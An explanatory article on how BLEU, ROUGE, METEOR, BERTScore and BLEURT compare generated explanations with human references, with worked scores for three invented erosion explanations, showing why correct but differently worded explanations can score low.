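# Why text-similarity metrics such as BLEURT can give correct generated explanations low scores

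## What the scores compare, and how word overlap is counted

Text-similarity metrics are formulas or models that score a generated text (the candidate) by comparing it with a text that a person wrote for the same purpose (the reference). They are therefore called reference-based metrics. Researchers designed the best-known ones for machine translation and summarisation, where human grading is slow and expensive, and later applied them to other kinds of generated text, including explanations. BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR are word-overlap metrics, which count the words and word sequences that the two texts share. The newer BERTScore and BLEURT use a language model to compare the texts.

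Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, describe the output of a text-similarity metric as the extent to which a candidate is similar to a reference. Suppose a model explains why a hillside is eroding (the candidate) and a geographer has explained the same thing (the reference). The metric compares only the two explanations, and uses no information from the hillside, a textbook or the person who asked. If the geographer made a mistake, a candidate that repeats it scores higher for doing so.

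*DesignQA* (Doris, Grandi and colleagues, 2024), a set of 1,451 questions about the rulebook of a student racing competition, scores some explanations in this way. In one part, a model looks at an engineering drawing of a car, decides whether the car complies with a rule, and explains the decision. For most of these questions, the researchers or members of an MIT racing team had written one explanation, and BLEU and ROUGE compared the model's explanation with it. On 120 questions about dimensions, OpenAI's GPT-4o, with the whole rulebook in its prompt, gave the right yes-or-no answer 82.5% of the time. Google's Gemini 1.0, working from retrieved extracts, was right 52.5% of the time, which is close to chance. Yet their explanations scored almost the same, at 0.175 and 0.176 on BLEU and 0.344 each on ROUGE. On a further 16 questions about how the car performs, Gemini had the lowest accuracy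 of the seven set-ups and the highest BLEU and ROUGE scores.

Sixteen questions is a small sample, and a model can give a right answer with a bad explanation. Still, no one could have told from the overlap scores alone which model could read the drawings. Doris and colleagues suspect that Gemini got high overlap scores because its explanations were short, like the human ones.

### Similarity, correctness and usefulness

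This small, made-up example shows the full calculation for each formula. The question is why deforestation causes erosion, and the 13-word reference is "Tree roots hold the soil in place, so clearing trees leads to erosion." There are three candidates to score against it.

- Candidate A: "Without trees, wind and rain wash the ground away."
- Candidate B: "Tree roots hold the soil in place, so planting trees leads to erosion."
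- Candidate C: "Clearing trees leads to erosion because tree roots hold the soil in place."

A is correct but focuses on what wind and rain do and leaves out the roots. C is correct but gives the reference's two halves in the opposite order. B is identical to the reference except that it replaces "clearing" with "planting", which makes it false.

Similarity is a relation between two texts, and B has a lot of it. Whether an explanation is correct depends on the world, because what it states must be true and must account for the thing it is meant to explain. Whether it is useful also depends on the reader, since it has to help somebody understand or do something. A true sentence about root systems in the vocabulary of soil mechanics might help an engineer but not a ten-year-old.

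People who rate explanations do distinguish such qualities when asked to. Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie (2021), in *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations*, had volunteers explain three small Bayesian networks, diagrams whose arrows show which events influence which others. A different group then rated the explanations from 1 to 7 for informativeness (how relevant the information is) and for clarity. "The grass is getting wet" had a median of 1.5 for informativeness and 7 for clarity, while an explanation of how subsidies and harvests affect a price had 6 for informativeness and 2.5 for clarity. Neither scale exactly measures correctness or usefulness, and the two ratings were closely correlated over the whole collection, but a single number could not have described either of these explanations.

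Similarity to a reference can stand in for correctness if the reference is correct and correct candidates are more similar to it than incorrect ones are. Translation comes reasonably close to meeting the second condition because the source sentence determines what the translation must express, and the translator chooses only how to express it. An explainer also chooses what to mention. An explanation of erosion, for example, could mention wind, rain or roots, and the question doesn't require it to mention roots.

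### Measuring agreement with people

The case for any of these metrics rests on evidence that its scores rise and fall with human ratings. Three correlation coefficients are commonly used to measure this, all ranging from −1 to 1. Pearson's coefficient measures how close the points come to a straight line on a plot of scores against ratings. Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's applied to ranks, so it measures whether the two orderings agree, whatever the distances between the values. Kendall's coefficient is the number of pairs of texts that the metric and the people put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs.

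The choice of correlation coefficient depends on the type of ratings. Clinciu and colleagues used Spearman because a scale from 1 to 7 is ordinal, meaning that a 6 is better than a 5, but the step from 5 to 6 may not be the same size as the step from 2 to 3.

A metric's agreement with human judgments can be measured across systems or across single texts, and this choice matters more than the size of the correlation coefficient. System-level agreement means that the metric ranks whole systems, by their average or pooled scores, as people do, while item-level agreement means that it ranks single texts as people do. A metric can have high system-level agreement but low item-level agreement, because errors on single texts may cancel out in an average. Interpreting a low score on one explanation requires item-level agreement, where word-overlap metrics have always been weakest.

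### BLEU

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues introduced the BLEU metric for machine translation in *BLEU* (2002). It was meant for developers to run every day to see whether a change had improved their system. They assumed that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one.

The basic unit is the n-gram, a sequence of n consecutive words. "Tree roots hold" contains three 1-grams, two 2-grams (bigrams) and one 3-gram. For each length, BLEU calculates the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. This share is a precision because its denominator is the number of n-grams in the candidate.

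Plain precision, the fraction of the candidate's words that occur in the reference, can be high even for a bad candidate. Papineni and colleagues give the example of the candidate "the the the the the the the" and the reference "The cat is on the mat". All seven words occur in the reference, so plain precision is 7/7. BLEU therefore clips the count, crediting each word at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. The reference contains "the" twice, so the precision falls to 2/7.

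BLEU then combines the precisions for word sequences of lengths 1 to 4 by taking their geometric mean, which is the fourth root of their product. Precision shrinks quickly as the sequences get longer, so single words would dominate an ordinary average.

Length is the remaining problem. The two-word candidate "of the" can have perfect precision against a long sentence that contains the phrase. The usual cure would be recall, the share of the reference that the candidate covers, but BLEU allows several references at once, and a candidate that covered the wording of all of them would be absurd. (The paper's illustration is "I always invariably perpetually do", which covers three references that each use one of the adverbs.) BLEU has a brevity penalty instead. With c for the candidate's length and r for the reference's, the formulas are:

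pₙ = clipped n-gram matches ÷ n-grams in the candidate

BP = 1 if c > r, otherwise exp(1 − r/c)

BLEU-4 = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BLEU-1 and BLEU-2 stop at single words and at bigrams. The scale runs from 0 to 1, though many papers multiply by 100.

In the tree-root example, lower-cased and without punctuation, candidate B shares 12 of its 13 words with the reference, 10 of its 12 bigrams, 8 of its 11 3-grams and 6 of its 10 4-grams. The product of those fractions is 0.336, and its fourth root is 0.761. B is as long as the reference, so the brevity penalty is 1 and the BLEU-4 score is also 0.761.

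Candidate C has the same four precisions as B and the same score of 0.761, because each consists of two unbroken runs from the reference with one foreign word between them, "planting" in B and "because" in C. The runs are 8 and 4 words long in B, and 7 and 5 in C, so both pairs contain the same number of n-grams at each of the four lengths. The formula does not account for the fact that "planting" reverses the meaning while "because" is a harmless conjunction.

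Candidate A shares two of its nine words with the reference, "trees" and "the", but no bigrams. BLEU-4 multiplies the precisions for n-grams of one to four words, so a single zero makes the score 0. BLEU-1 uses only the single-word precision, 2/9, which is multiplied by a brevity penalty of 0.641 (for 9 words against 13) to give 0.142. Scores of zero are common for explanations that people like. Clinciu and colleagues show three explanations that received the top median rating on both scales, including "The alarm is triggered by a burglary or an earthquake", and all three have a BLEU-4 of 0.00. *DesignQA* reports BLEU-2 because its BLEU-4 scores were so uniformly close to zero.

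Extra length can also lower a candidate's score. If a candidate copies the reference word for word and adds 13 words of correct detail, its BLEU-4 is 0.468, well below that of the false candidate B. The copied part already matches every n-gram in the reference, so with clipping the added words can't add any matches, but they roughly double the denominators. Doris and colleagues noticed that many models wrote explanations much longer than the human ones, which would have lowered their scores for this reason.

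**Smoothing.** The zeros arise because people use BLEU on single sentences, though it was designed for whole test sets. It pools the n-gram counts over the whole set before dividing, and in hundreds of sentences some 4-gram will match. If A, B and C are treated as a test set of three, the pooled counts are 26/35, 20/32, 16/29 and 12/26. With a brevity penalty of 0.892, these give a corpus BLEU of 0.523, which hides the single-sentence zero.

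For single sentences, smoothing methods replace a zero count with a small value. *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU* (Chen and Cherry, 2014) tests seven of them. One replaces each zero count with 0.1, which raises candidate A's score from 0 to 0.018. Another, from the official scoring script of NIST, the US standards institute, uses 1/2 for the first zero, 1/4 for the next and so on, which gives A a score of 0.036. A third adds 1 to the matches and to the totals for every length above single words, which gives A 0.093. The highest of these scores is about five times the lowest for the same sentence and reference, so a low sentence-level BLEU score means little without the name of its smoothing method.

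For translations into English, Chen and Cherry found an item-level Kendall correlation with human judgements of 0.165 without smoothing and 0.236 with the best smoothing method. Even the higher correlation means that about 62% of pairs are ranked in the right order, compared with 50% by guessing.

Papineni and colleagues acknowledged that BLEU can misjudge single sentences. For example, a system that writes "East Asian economy" scores much lower if every reference has "economy of East Asia". They accepted this because they expected such errors to cancel out when systems are compared, since all systems are scored the same way and the references come from several translators with different styles. In their test of five "systems", two of which were human translators, BLEU had a correlation of 0.99 with the ratings of ten native English speakers and 0.96 with those of ten native Chinese speakers.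 This was an easy test, because there were only five systems and they included both poor machine output and human work. The English speakers, whose ratings BLEU matched most closely, also judged only readability and fluency.

The argument that differences in wording cancel out over many items applies poorly to explanations with a single reference. Unlucky phrasing occasionally affects every system, so its effects can average out. But if one person wrote all the references and always explains erosion by starting with plant roots, a model that habitually explains it by wind and rain loses points on every such item, and averaging over a thousand of them does not remove the loss.

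With more than one reference, BLEU counts an n-gram as a match if any reference contains it, clips each count at the highest count in any single reference, and uses the reference length closest to the candidate's. Scores therefore rise with more references. In the original BLEU experiment, the same human translator scored 0.257 against two references and 0.347 against four. Adding candidate C to the tree-root example as a second reference raises C's score to 1 and leaves B's at 0.761, so the correct text C now scores higher than B. A still scores 0, because the new reference makes the same point as the first in a different order, and only a reference about wind and rain would raise A's score.

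*A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) shows that the name BLEU covers a family of calculations. Besides smoothing and the number of references, the score depends on how a program splits text into words and whether it ignores capitals. Changing only how the reference was processed moved one translation system's score by up to 1.8 points on the 100-point scale, more than the improvement many papers claim. The effect on a single sentence can be far larger. If a script splits the tree-root sentences only at spaces and leaves capitals and punctuation as they are, "place," no longer matches "place." and "Clearing" no longer matches "clearing", so candidate C drops from 0.761 to 0.387. Candidate B keeps its 0.761 because its capitals and commas are in the same places as the reference's. Post released a tool, sacreBLEU, which splits the text itself and prints a line recording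 the settings. Papers can quote that line so that readers have less to guess.

### ROUGE

ROUGE, a metric for summaries, appeared two years after BLEU. In *ROUGE*, Lin presents it as a package of several measures, so "the ROUGE score" is even less specific than "the BLEU score".

ROUGE-N measures n-gram recall, which is the number of matching n-grams divided by the number in the reference. Dividing by the reference count suits summarisation, where the main concern is leaving out something important. In the example, ROUGE-1 is 12/13, or 0.923, for both B and C, and 2/13, or 0.154, for A. ROUGE-2 is 0.833 for B and C and 0 for A. The long candidate that repeats the reference and adds 13 more words has perfect ROUGE-N recall, because the denominator counts only the n-grams in the reference.

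ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a reference of m words and a candidate of n words:

recall = LCS ÷ m

precision = LCS ÷ n

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Lin motivates ROUGE-L with the reference "police killed the gunman". Both "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" share one bigram with it, so ROUGE-2 gives them the same score. ROUGE-L gives the first 0.75 and the second 0.5. This ranking is correct because the second sentence's word order reverses who killed whom.

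Swapping the two halves of an explanation often leaves its meaning unchanged, but it can lower the ROUGE-L score. Candidate B has 12 words in the same order as the reference, and its ROUGE-L F1 is 0.923. In candidate C, the longest common subsequence is "tree roots hold the soil in place", which is seven words, so the F1 is 7/13, or 0.538. The other five matching words, "clearing trees leads to erosion", aren't counted because they come before those seven in C and after them in the reference. Lin acknowledges this weakness, that ROUGE-L counts one common sequence and ignores any others. Candidate A's two matching words, "trees" and "the", are in the opposite order in the reference, so only one counts and the F1 is 0.091.

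So the false explanation scores much higher than the correct, reordered one, though the gap depends partly on punctuation. A summary-level version of the score, meant for texts of several sentences, compares each reference sentence with every candidate sentence and pools the matches. If a full stop separates the two halves in both the reference and C, and C drops "because", the order of the halves no longer matters and C scores 0.960.

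ROUGE-S, another metric in the package, counts pairs of words that appear in the same order in both texts, with any gap between them. Both halves of C contribute to its score of 0.397, but B scores 0.846 and A scores 0.

Two papers can report "ROUGE-L" and mean different quantities, because the formula in the original experiments put all the weight on recall, while Doris and colleagues use the balanced F1 given above. Lin tested the metric on data from the Document Understanding Conference, a US government summarisation contest, in which judges estimated how much of the content of one human summary each candidate covered. System-level Pearson correlations with those estimates reached 0.99 for single-document summaries in 2002. For summaries of several documents in 2001, the correlation for ROUGE-L was 0.49 with one reference and 0.56 with three when the summaries were 100 words long, and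 just over 0.8 when they were 200 or 400 words long. Coverage of a reference is a kind of similarity, so the experiment showed that counting words can approximate a person's opinion of how much two texts have in common. The judges were not asked whether a summary was true or whether it helped them.

### METEOR

In *METEOR*, Banerjee and Lavie (2005) aim to fix BLEU's flaws as a machine translation metric, particularly for scoring single sentences. They object that BLEU doesn't measure recall and that its use of the geometric mean can make sentence scores meaningless.

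METEOR first pairs up words, each word with at most one partner in the other text. It starts with identical words, then pairs words with the same stem ("computer" and "computers"), then words that WordNet, a large electronic thesaurus, lists as synonyms. Where several pairings are possible, it prefers the one with the fewest crossing lines. From the pairs it calculates a precision P and a recall R and combines them with most of the weight on recall:

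Fmean = 10PR ÷ (R + 9P)

Word order enters through the number of chunks, the unbroken runs into which the paired words fall:

penalty = 0.5 × (chunks ÷ paired words)³

score = Fmean × (1 − penalty)

Later releases have other constants and give other numbers.

In each of candidates B and C, 12 words match words in the reference and form two chunks. Precision and recall are both 12/13, the penalty is 0.002, and both candidates score 0.921. The reordering in C lowers the METEOR score far less than the ROUGE-L score, because swapping two long blocks creates only one break. The falsehood in B lowers the METEOR score by the same small amount.

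Candidate A scores 0.079 when only identical words count. If the synonym step pairs "ground" with "soil", A has three matches, two of them adjacent, and its score rises to 0.203. That is still far below the false text's score, because wind, rain and washing away have no counterpart in the reference, and a synonym list only helps when the same point is worded differently.

Across seven Chinese-to-English translation systems, METEOR's system-level scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.964 with human ratings, compared with 0.817 for BLEU. For individual sentences, Banerjee and Lavie found that METEOR's average correlation was 0.347 for Arabic and 0.331 for Chinese. Part of the shortfall came from disagreement among the human judges. Adjusting the ratings for differences between judges raised the correlations to 0.403 and 0.365.

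The scores for the three candidates are as follows.

| Metric | A: correct, other focus | B: false | C: correct, reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.142 | 0.923 | 0.923 |
| BLEU-4, unsmoothed | 0 | 0.761 | 0.761 |
| BLEU-4, add-one smoothing | 0.093 | 0.781 | 0.781 |
| ROUGE-1, recall | 0.154 | 0.923 | 0.923 |
| ROUGE-2, recall | 0 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| ROUGE-L, F1 | 0.091 | 0.923 | 0.538 |
| ROUGE-S, F1 | 0 | 0.846 | 0.397 |
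| METEOR, identical words only | 0.079 | 0.921 | 0.921 |

In every row, the false text, B, scores at least as high as both correct ones. Suppose a reader rates C at 7, A at 6 and B at 1. BLEU-4 also ranks C above A, but it ranks B above A and ties B with C. Chen and Cherry count such a tie as half an agreement and half a disagreement, which makes Kendall's coefficient 0. ROUGE-L ranks B above both correct texts, and its coefficient is −0.33. Three invented sentences can't establish how often this happens with real explanations, but they show that it can happen when one text has a single wrong word in an otherwise faithful copy and a correct explanation mentions the rain first.

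## How BERTScore and BLEURT produce a score

Word-overlap metrics such as BLEU and METEOR give little credit for making the same point in other words. In *BERTScore*, Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) give the example of the reference "people like foreign cars". Both metrics score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", though only the second means roughly the same as the reference. BERTScore and BLEURT instead compare texts using BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT represents words as lists of numbers, and words with related meanings tend to have similar numbers, so a paraphrase can score well without sharing any words with the reference.

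BERTScore calculates a score from BERT's output using a simple, fixed formula. BLEURT is a copy of BERT that Google researchers trained further to output a rating directly.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a language model uses to represent a piece of text. BERT splits a text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones, and produces one embedding for each token. In the large version of BERT, each embedding has 1,024 numbers. BERT learned to compute these numbers during training by repeatedly predicting missing words from the words around them, and nobody chose what each number means.

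BERT's embeddings are contextual, meaning that a word's vector depends on the text around it, whereas older static embeddings gave a word the same vector wherever it occurred. BERT starts with a fixed vector for each token and passes the sequence through a stack of layers. Each layer recalculates every token's vector from a weighted mixture of all the vectors in the sequence. "Soil" therefore has one vector in "roots hold the soil in place" and a different one in "don't soil your shirt".

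Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

cosine similarity of u and v = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …) ÷ (length of u × length of v)

To calculate the cosine similarity of two vectors, multiply their corresponding numbers, add the products and divide the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers, and that "soil" were (3, 4), "ground" (4, 3) and "wind" (4, −3). All three vectors have length 5, so the cosine similarity of "soil" and "ground" is (12 + 12) ÷ 25, or 0.96, and that of "soil" and "wind" is (12 − 12) ÷ 25, or 0.

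Similar vectors do not guarantee similar meanings. Because BERT learned by filling gaps, words that fit the same gaps tend to end up with similar vectors. "Planting" fits the gap in "so … trees leads to" about as well as "clearing" does, so the two words probably have quite similar vectors, even though swapping one for the other is what makes candidate B's explanation of erosion false.

### BERTScore

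BERTScore embeds the candidate and the reference separately and calculates the cosine similarity between every candidate token and every reference token. It then matches each token to the most similar token in the other text. Zhang and colleagues call this greedy matching, because a token takes its best match even if another token has already taken the same one. The score consists of three numbers:

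precision = average of the candidate tokens' best similarities

recall = average of the reference tokens' best similarities

The third number, the F1, combines precision and recall by the same formula as in ROUGE-L.

The following similarities are invented, for a candidate of two tokens and a reference of three.

| | Reference token 1 | Reference token 2 | Reference token 3 | Best in row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
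| Candidate token 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Candidate token 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Best in column | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | |

Precision is the average of the best values in the rows, (0.8 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 0.70. Recall is the average of the best values in the columns, (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.6) ÷ 3 = 0.633. The F1 is 0.665. Candidate token 2 is the best match for two reference tokens, and the formula counts it both times. BLEU's clipping prevents such double counting, but BERTScore has no equivalent.

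Now suppose the candidate has a third token, which adds a true point missing from the reference. Its similarities to the three reference tokens are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3. Recall stays at 0.633 because the new token isn't the best match for any reference token, but precision falls to (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.3) ÷ 3 = 0.567 and F1 to 0.598. A false token with the same similarities would lower the score by the same amount.

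Leaving something out lowers recall, not precision. Suppose the candidate has its original two tokens and the reference gains a fourth, whose similarities to the candidate's tokens are 0.3 and 0.2. Precision stays at 0.70, but recall falls to 0.55 and F1 to 0.616. The drop is the same whether or not the explanation needed the missing point.

Candidate A explains erosion by wind and rain. The words "wind" and "rain" have no close match in the reference, which lowers precision, and the reference's "roots" has no close match in the candidate, which lowers recall. Its BERTScore won't be 0, as its BLEU-4 score is, because every token has some best match, however poor. Candidate B shares 12 of its 13 words with the reference. If those words all matched at 1 and "planting" matched "clearing" at 0.6 (another invented figure), its precision and recall would both be 0.969. The shared words would actually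 match at slightly below 1, because the changed word alters the context of all the others.

Word order affects BERTScore only through the contextual embeddings, because the matching step ignores it. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this is enough to detect a reversed meaning, using PAWS, a dataset of sentence pairs made by swapping words, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". They measured how often a pair with the same meaning scores higher than a pair with different meanings, where guessing gives 0.5. BLEU reached 0.527, ROUGE-L 0.536 and the BERTScore F1 0.685. Contextual embeddings help, but the pair with different meanings still scored higher in nearly a third of comparisons.

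Zhang and colleagues recommend BERTScore's F1 as more reliable than its precision or recall, mainly because of results on translation data. For image captions, however, recall agreed best with human judgements. They compared the BERTScore results of twelve systems from a 2015 captioning contest with the share of each system's captions that people considered at least as good as a human caption. Recall had a Pearson correlation of 0.888 with that share, compared with 0.322 for F1 and −0.105 for precision.

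A likely reason is that caption writers can choose what to mention. A caption can correctly describe something in the picture that none of the roughly five reference captions mentions. This lowers precision, but a person looking at the picture has no reason to object. Twelve systems is a small sample, but the gap is very wide, and writers of explanations have at least as much freedom. Someone who has only an F1 score for a set of explanations should therefore also get the precision and recall. Low precision with high recall means that the candidates cover the reference and add content that may well be correct.

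**Rare words.** All tokens normally count equally, so "the" has as much influence as "erosion". An optional weighting, called inverse document frequency (idf), gives rare words more influence:

idf(word) = −log(share of the reference texts that contain the word)

With idf weighting, a word that occurs in every reference has a weight of 0, and one that occurs in 1 of 100 references has a weight of 4.6. The logarithm would be undefined for words that occur in no reference, so BERTScore uses a small correction that gives them the highest weight. If an explanation makes a point that no reference makes, the words of that point should therefore count most in precision. In the captioning test, idf weighting raised the correlation for recall from 0.888 to 0.917. In translation, it sometimes helped a little and sometimes didn't help.

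A BERTScore also depends on which model supplies the embeddings and which layer they come from. Zhang and colleagues tried twelve models and recommend the 24-layer RoBERTa-large, a later relative of BERT, for English. They used human ratings of translations from 2016 to pick the best layer of each model. Ratings affect the score only through this choice, because BERTScore is not trained to predict them. If there are several references, BERTScore compares the candidate with each one and reports the highest score.

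### From a pair of texts to a rating: BLEURT

BLEURT joins the reference and the candidate into one sequence and passes it through BERT. Each layer updates every token's vector using information from both texts, so the comparison happens inside the model, with no matching step afterwards.

BERT places a special token, the classification token, at the front of every sequence. After the last layer, BLEURT uses this token's vector as a summary of the whole pair, and a linear layer turns the vector into a single number:

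predicted rating = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + b

Here the v's are the numbers in the vector, and the w's and b are further numbers that the model learns in training. The training data are pairs of texts with human ratings, and the training procedure minimises the squared error:

loss = average of (human rating − predicted rating)²

Training reduces the loss by adjusting the w's, b, and BERT's own parameters. An error of 20 points adds four times as much to the loss as an error of 10.

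Under squared error, the best single prediction for a group of cases is their average. If the training data contain ten pairs that the model can't tell apart, with ratings scattered between 20 and 80, the model minimizes its loss by predicting the mean of the ten ratings. A BLEURT score is therefore best understood as an estimate of the average rating that people gave to similar pairs in the training data, so the meaning of an explanation's score depends on which pairs those were.

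A low BLEURT score is also harder to explain than a low BERTScore. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (Leiter et al., 2022) describes a trade-off in which simple formulas such as BLEU are easy to interpret but of low quality, while better metrics are typically black boxes. BERTScore is partly interpretable because, although its embeddings are opaque, anyone can print the table of similarities and find the words without a good match. BLEURT provides only the final number, so the practical way to find the cause of a low score is to change the text and score it again.

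### Training on altered Wikipedia sentences

Sellam and colleagues had few human ratings to train on. They used ratings published by WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, which runs a contest for metrics. For the 2017 contest, they had only 5,360 rated translations for training, so they added a stage between BERT's original training and the training on ratings. For this stage, they automatically altered 1.8 million Wikipedia passages in several ways to produce about 6.5 million pairs of an original and an altered text. The original serves as the reference and the altered text as the candidate.

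The alterations are easiest to see with the tree-root reference, "Tree roots hold the soil in place, so clearing trees leads to erosion." The altered sentences here are invented.

- Mask-filling blanks out up to 15 tokens, either scattered or in a row, and BERT fills the gaps. A possible result is "Tree roots hold the water in place, so clearing trees leads to flooding." The sentence stays fluent while its content changes.
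- Back-translation sends the sentence through a translation program into another language and back. This might produce "The roots of trees keep the soil in place, so felling trees causes erosion." The main aim is a paraphrase, but Sellam and colleagues also wanted the program's mistakes, as examples of realistic errors.
- Word dropping deletes a random number of words, up to the whole sentence, from about 30% of the texts that the other two methods produce. "Tree hold soil, clearing leads erosion" would be a mild case. The purpose was to prepare BLEURT for systems that break off or output nothing.

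For each of these millions of pairs, Sellam and colleagues used existing metrics and models to calculate several training signals in place of human ratings.

| Signal | What BLEURT learns to predict |
|---|---|
| BLEU | The sentence-level BLEU score |
| ROUGE | The precision, recall and F1 of ROUGE-N |
| BERTScore | The precision, recall and F1 of BERTScore |
| Back-translation likelihood | How probable a translation model makes one text as a back-translation of the other, in both directions, via French and via German |
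| Entailment | The probabilities that the original implies the altered text, contradicts it, or does neither |
| Back-translation flag | Whether the altered text came from back-translation or from mask-filling |

Each signal has its own linear layer on top of the classification token's vector, and the total loss is a weighted sum of the separate losses. Sellam and colleagues chose the loss weights by trying combinations and keeping the one that worked best on translation ratings from 2017. After this stage, they discarded the extra layers but kept the changes to BERT's parameters.

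The additional Wikipedia stage improved BLEURT's agreement with human ratings and made it more robust to differences between training and test data. For Chinese-to-English translations in 2017, it raised the smaller version's Kendall correlation with the ratings by 7.4 points on a 100-point scale. Sellam and colleagues also trained BLEURT mostly on poor translations and tested it mostly on good ones. Without the Wikipedia stage, BLEURT agreed with the ratings less than sentence-level BLEU did once the skew had cut the training data to a fifth. BLEURT with the stage did worse than BLEU and BERTScore only in the most extreme set-up, which kept 11.9% of the training data.

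Sellam and colleagues tested which signals helped BLEURT with an ablation experiment, which removes parts of a system to see what each one does. They trained versions on one signal alone and versions on all signals except one, then compared how well each version agreed with the 2017 translation ratings. BERTScore, entailment and back-translation likelihood all helped. BLEU and ROUGE made the results worse, both alone and as part of the full set. Sellam and colleagues conclude that learning to predict a metric that agrees poorly with people can harm the model.

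"BLEURT: Learning Robust Metrics for Text Generation" nevertheless leaves open whether later versions should drop the BLEU and ROUGE training signals, because either metric might agree better with people on some future task. The version it describes was trained on both, so it learned partly to reproduce word overlap. This may make it score unusual wording somewhat lower than it should, though the ablation measured agreement with ratings of translations and did not isolate the effect of wording.

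### What BLEURT learned to treat as a bad text

The last stage of BLEURT's training uses human ratings, and the question the raters answered largely determines what the score means. According to Google Research's BLEURT documentation, most of the ratings come from people who said how far they agreed that a translation "adequately expresses the meaning of the reference". Their answers also tended to reflect the text's fluency. Google Research adds that artificial noise in the training data further blurs the distinction between meaning and fluency.

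Candidate A explains erosion well, but it does not express the meaning of a sentence about tree roots. A careful rater answering the WMT question would give it a low rating, and if BLEURT predicted this rating, it would be working as intended.

In translation such a rating is fair, because the source sentence fixes the content. A translation metric's training data therefore contain many candidates that differ from the reference in content, and nearly all of them are errors. The methods used to alter the Wikipedia texts aren't designed to produce a second correct account of the same thing either. Mask-filling changes the content at random, back-translation tries to preserve it, and word dropping removes some of it. These training data suggest that BLEURT has had little opportunity to learn that a text can differ from the reference in content and still be good.

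Like the word-overlap metrics, BLEURT and BERTScore don't take the question or the facts to be explained as input. BERT absorbed some general knowledge from its training texts, so "planting trees leads to erosion" might produce a slightly odd vector. But the raters compared translations with references, so training BLEURT on their ratings doesn't specifically reward it for checking whether a claim is true.

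BLEURT may do better on candidate B than a word-overlap metric does, because its entailment signal separates contradiction from mere difference. A classifier might well label "planting trees leads to erosion" as contradicting the reference, and A as neither following from it nor contradicting it. A model that kept this distinction could score A above B. The later training on translation ratings works against this, because it lowers the score for unrelated content as well. The design alone doesn't show which influence is stronger, and the answer may differ between versions of BLEURT.

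Explanations are also very different from the texts that BLEURT learned from. Sellam and Parikh (2020), in *Evaluating Natural Language Generation with BLEURT*, say that the available WMT data contains about 260,000 ratings, all for news. They warn that a metric trained on such ratings is likely to be less accurate on texts from another domain, and may also be less accurate on texts that are better than those in its training data. Both conditions apply when a current language model explains why soil erodes. The tests with skewed data showed that the Wikipedia stage reduces this problem, but those tests covered only translation.

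### BLEURT-20 and the other checkpoints

"BLEURT" can refer to any of several released versions of the trained model, called checkpoints. The first ones worked only for English. *Learning to Evaluate Translation Beyond English* (2020) extended the method to other languages, and in October 2021 Google Research began recommending a multilingual checkpoint, BLEURT-20.

In *Learning Compact Metrics for MT*, the research behind BLEURT-20, Pu, Chung and colleagues (2021) replaced BERT with RemBERT, a model with 32 layers and 579 million parameters that had been trained on text in 104 languages. They then trained it on 479,000 rated translations. The rest of the architecture is the same, with a joint sequence, one summary vector and a linear layer.

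BLEURT-20, the released checkpoint, has a simpler training recipe than the original. According to *BLEURT Checkpoints*, a page in the software's documentation, it was trained on about 430,000 rated pairs from WMT and about 160,000 artificial pairs. Some of the artificial pairs are "perfect", with the reference copied as the candidate, and others are "catastrophic", with randomly chosen tokens. The page mentions no training stage with BLEU and ROUGE signals, so the ablation result applies to the older English checkpoints and probably not to BLEURT-20.

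The artificial pairs set the top of the scale at an exact copy of the reference. In an example on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, a version of BLEURT-20 scores an identical pair of sentences at 0.999. It gives 0.793 to the candidate "this looks like a random sentence" when the reference is "this is a random sentence", although the two differ in meaning only in that the candidate is a little less definite.

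Several practical details can change a BLEURT score without any change in the quality of the explanation:

- **The default checkpoint.** If a user doesn't name a checkpoint, the software runs a tiny test model with two layers. Google Research calls it very inaccurate and advises against using it. Scores from different checkpoints are not comparable, so a BLEURT score without the checkpoint's name is hard to interpret.
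- **Length.** The reference and the candidate share a fixed number of tokens, 512 for BLEURT-20 and either 128 or 512 for the older checkpoints. The software cuts off whatever exceeds the limit. At a rough 1.3 tokens per English word, 512 tokens have room for two explanations of just under 200 words each, and 128 tokens for two of just under 50. A correct point beyond the cut can't raise the score.
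- **Compressed versions.** BLEURT-20 takes about 80 minutes to score 1,000 pairs on a computer without a graphics processor, before any optimisation. The smallest of three compressed versions takes under three minutes. Pu and colleagues made such versions by training small models to imitate the large one's scores on some 80 million altered Wikipedia sentences. The small models agree somewhat less well with human ratings, and their scores are not directly comparable with the original's.

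Google Research describes BLEURT scores as noisy and recommends averaging them over a whole collection of texts when evaluating a system. As with BLEU, however, averaging does not remove a systematic penalty for explanations that focus on something different from the reference text.

Users can also continue training BLEURT on their own ratings, which should work better than using it unchanged, according to its description in Hugging Face's evaluation library. With enough rated explanations, including good ones that differ from their references, BLEURT could learn more suitable criteria for what makes a text bad, but it still wouldn't take the question as input.

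### Later metrics for translation

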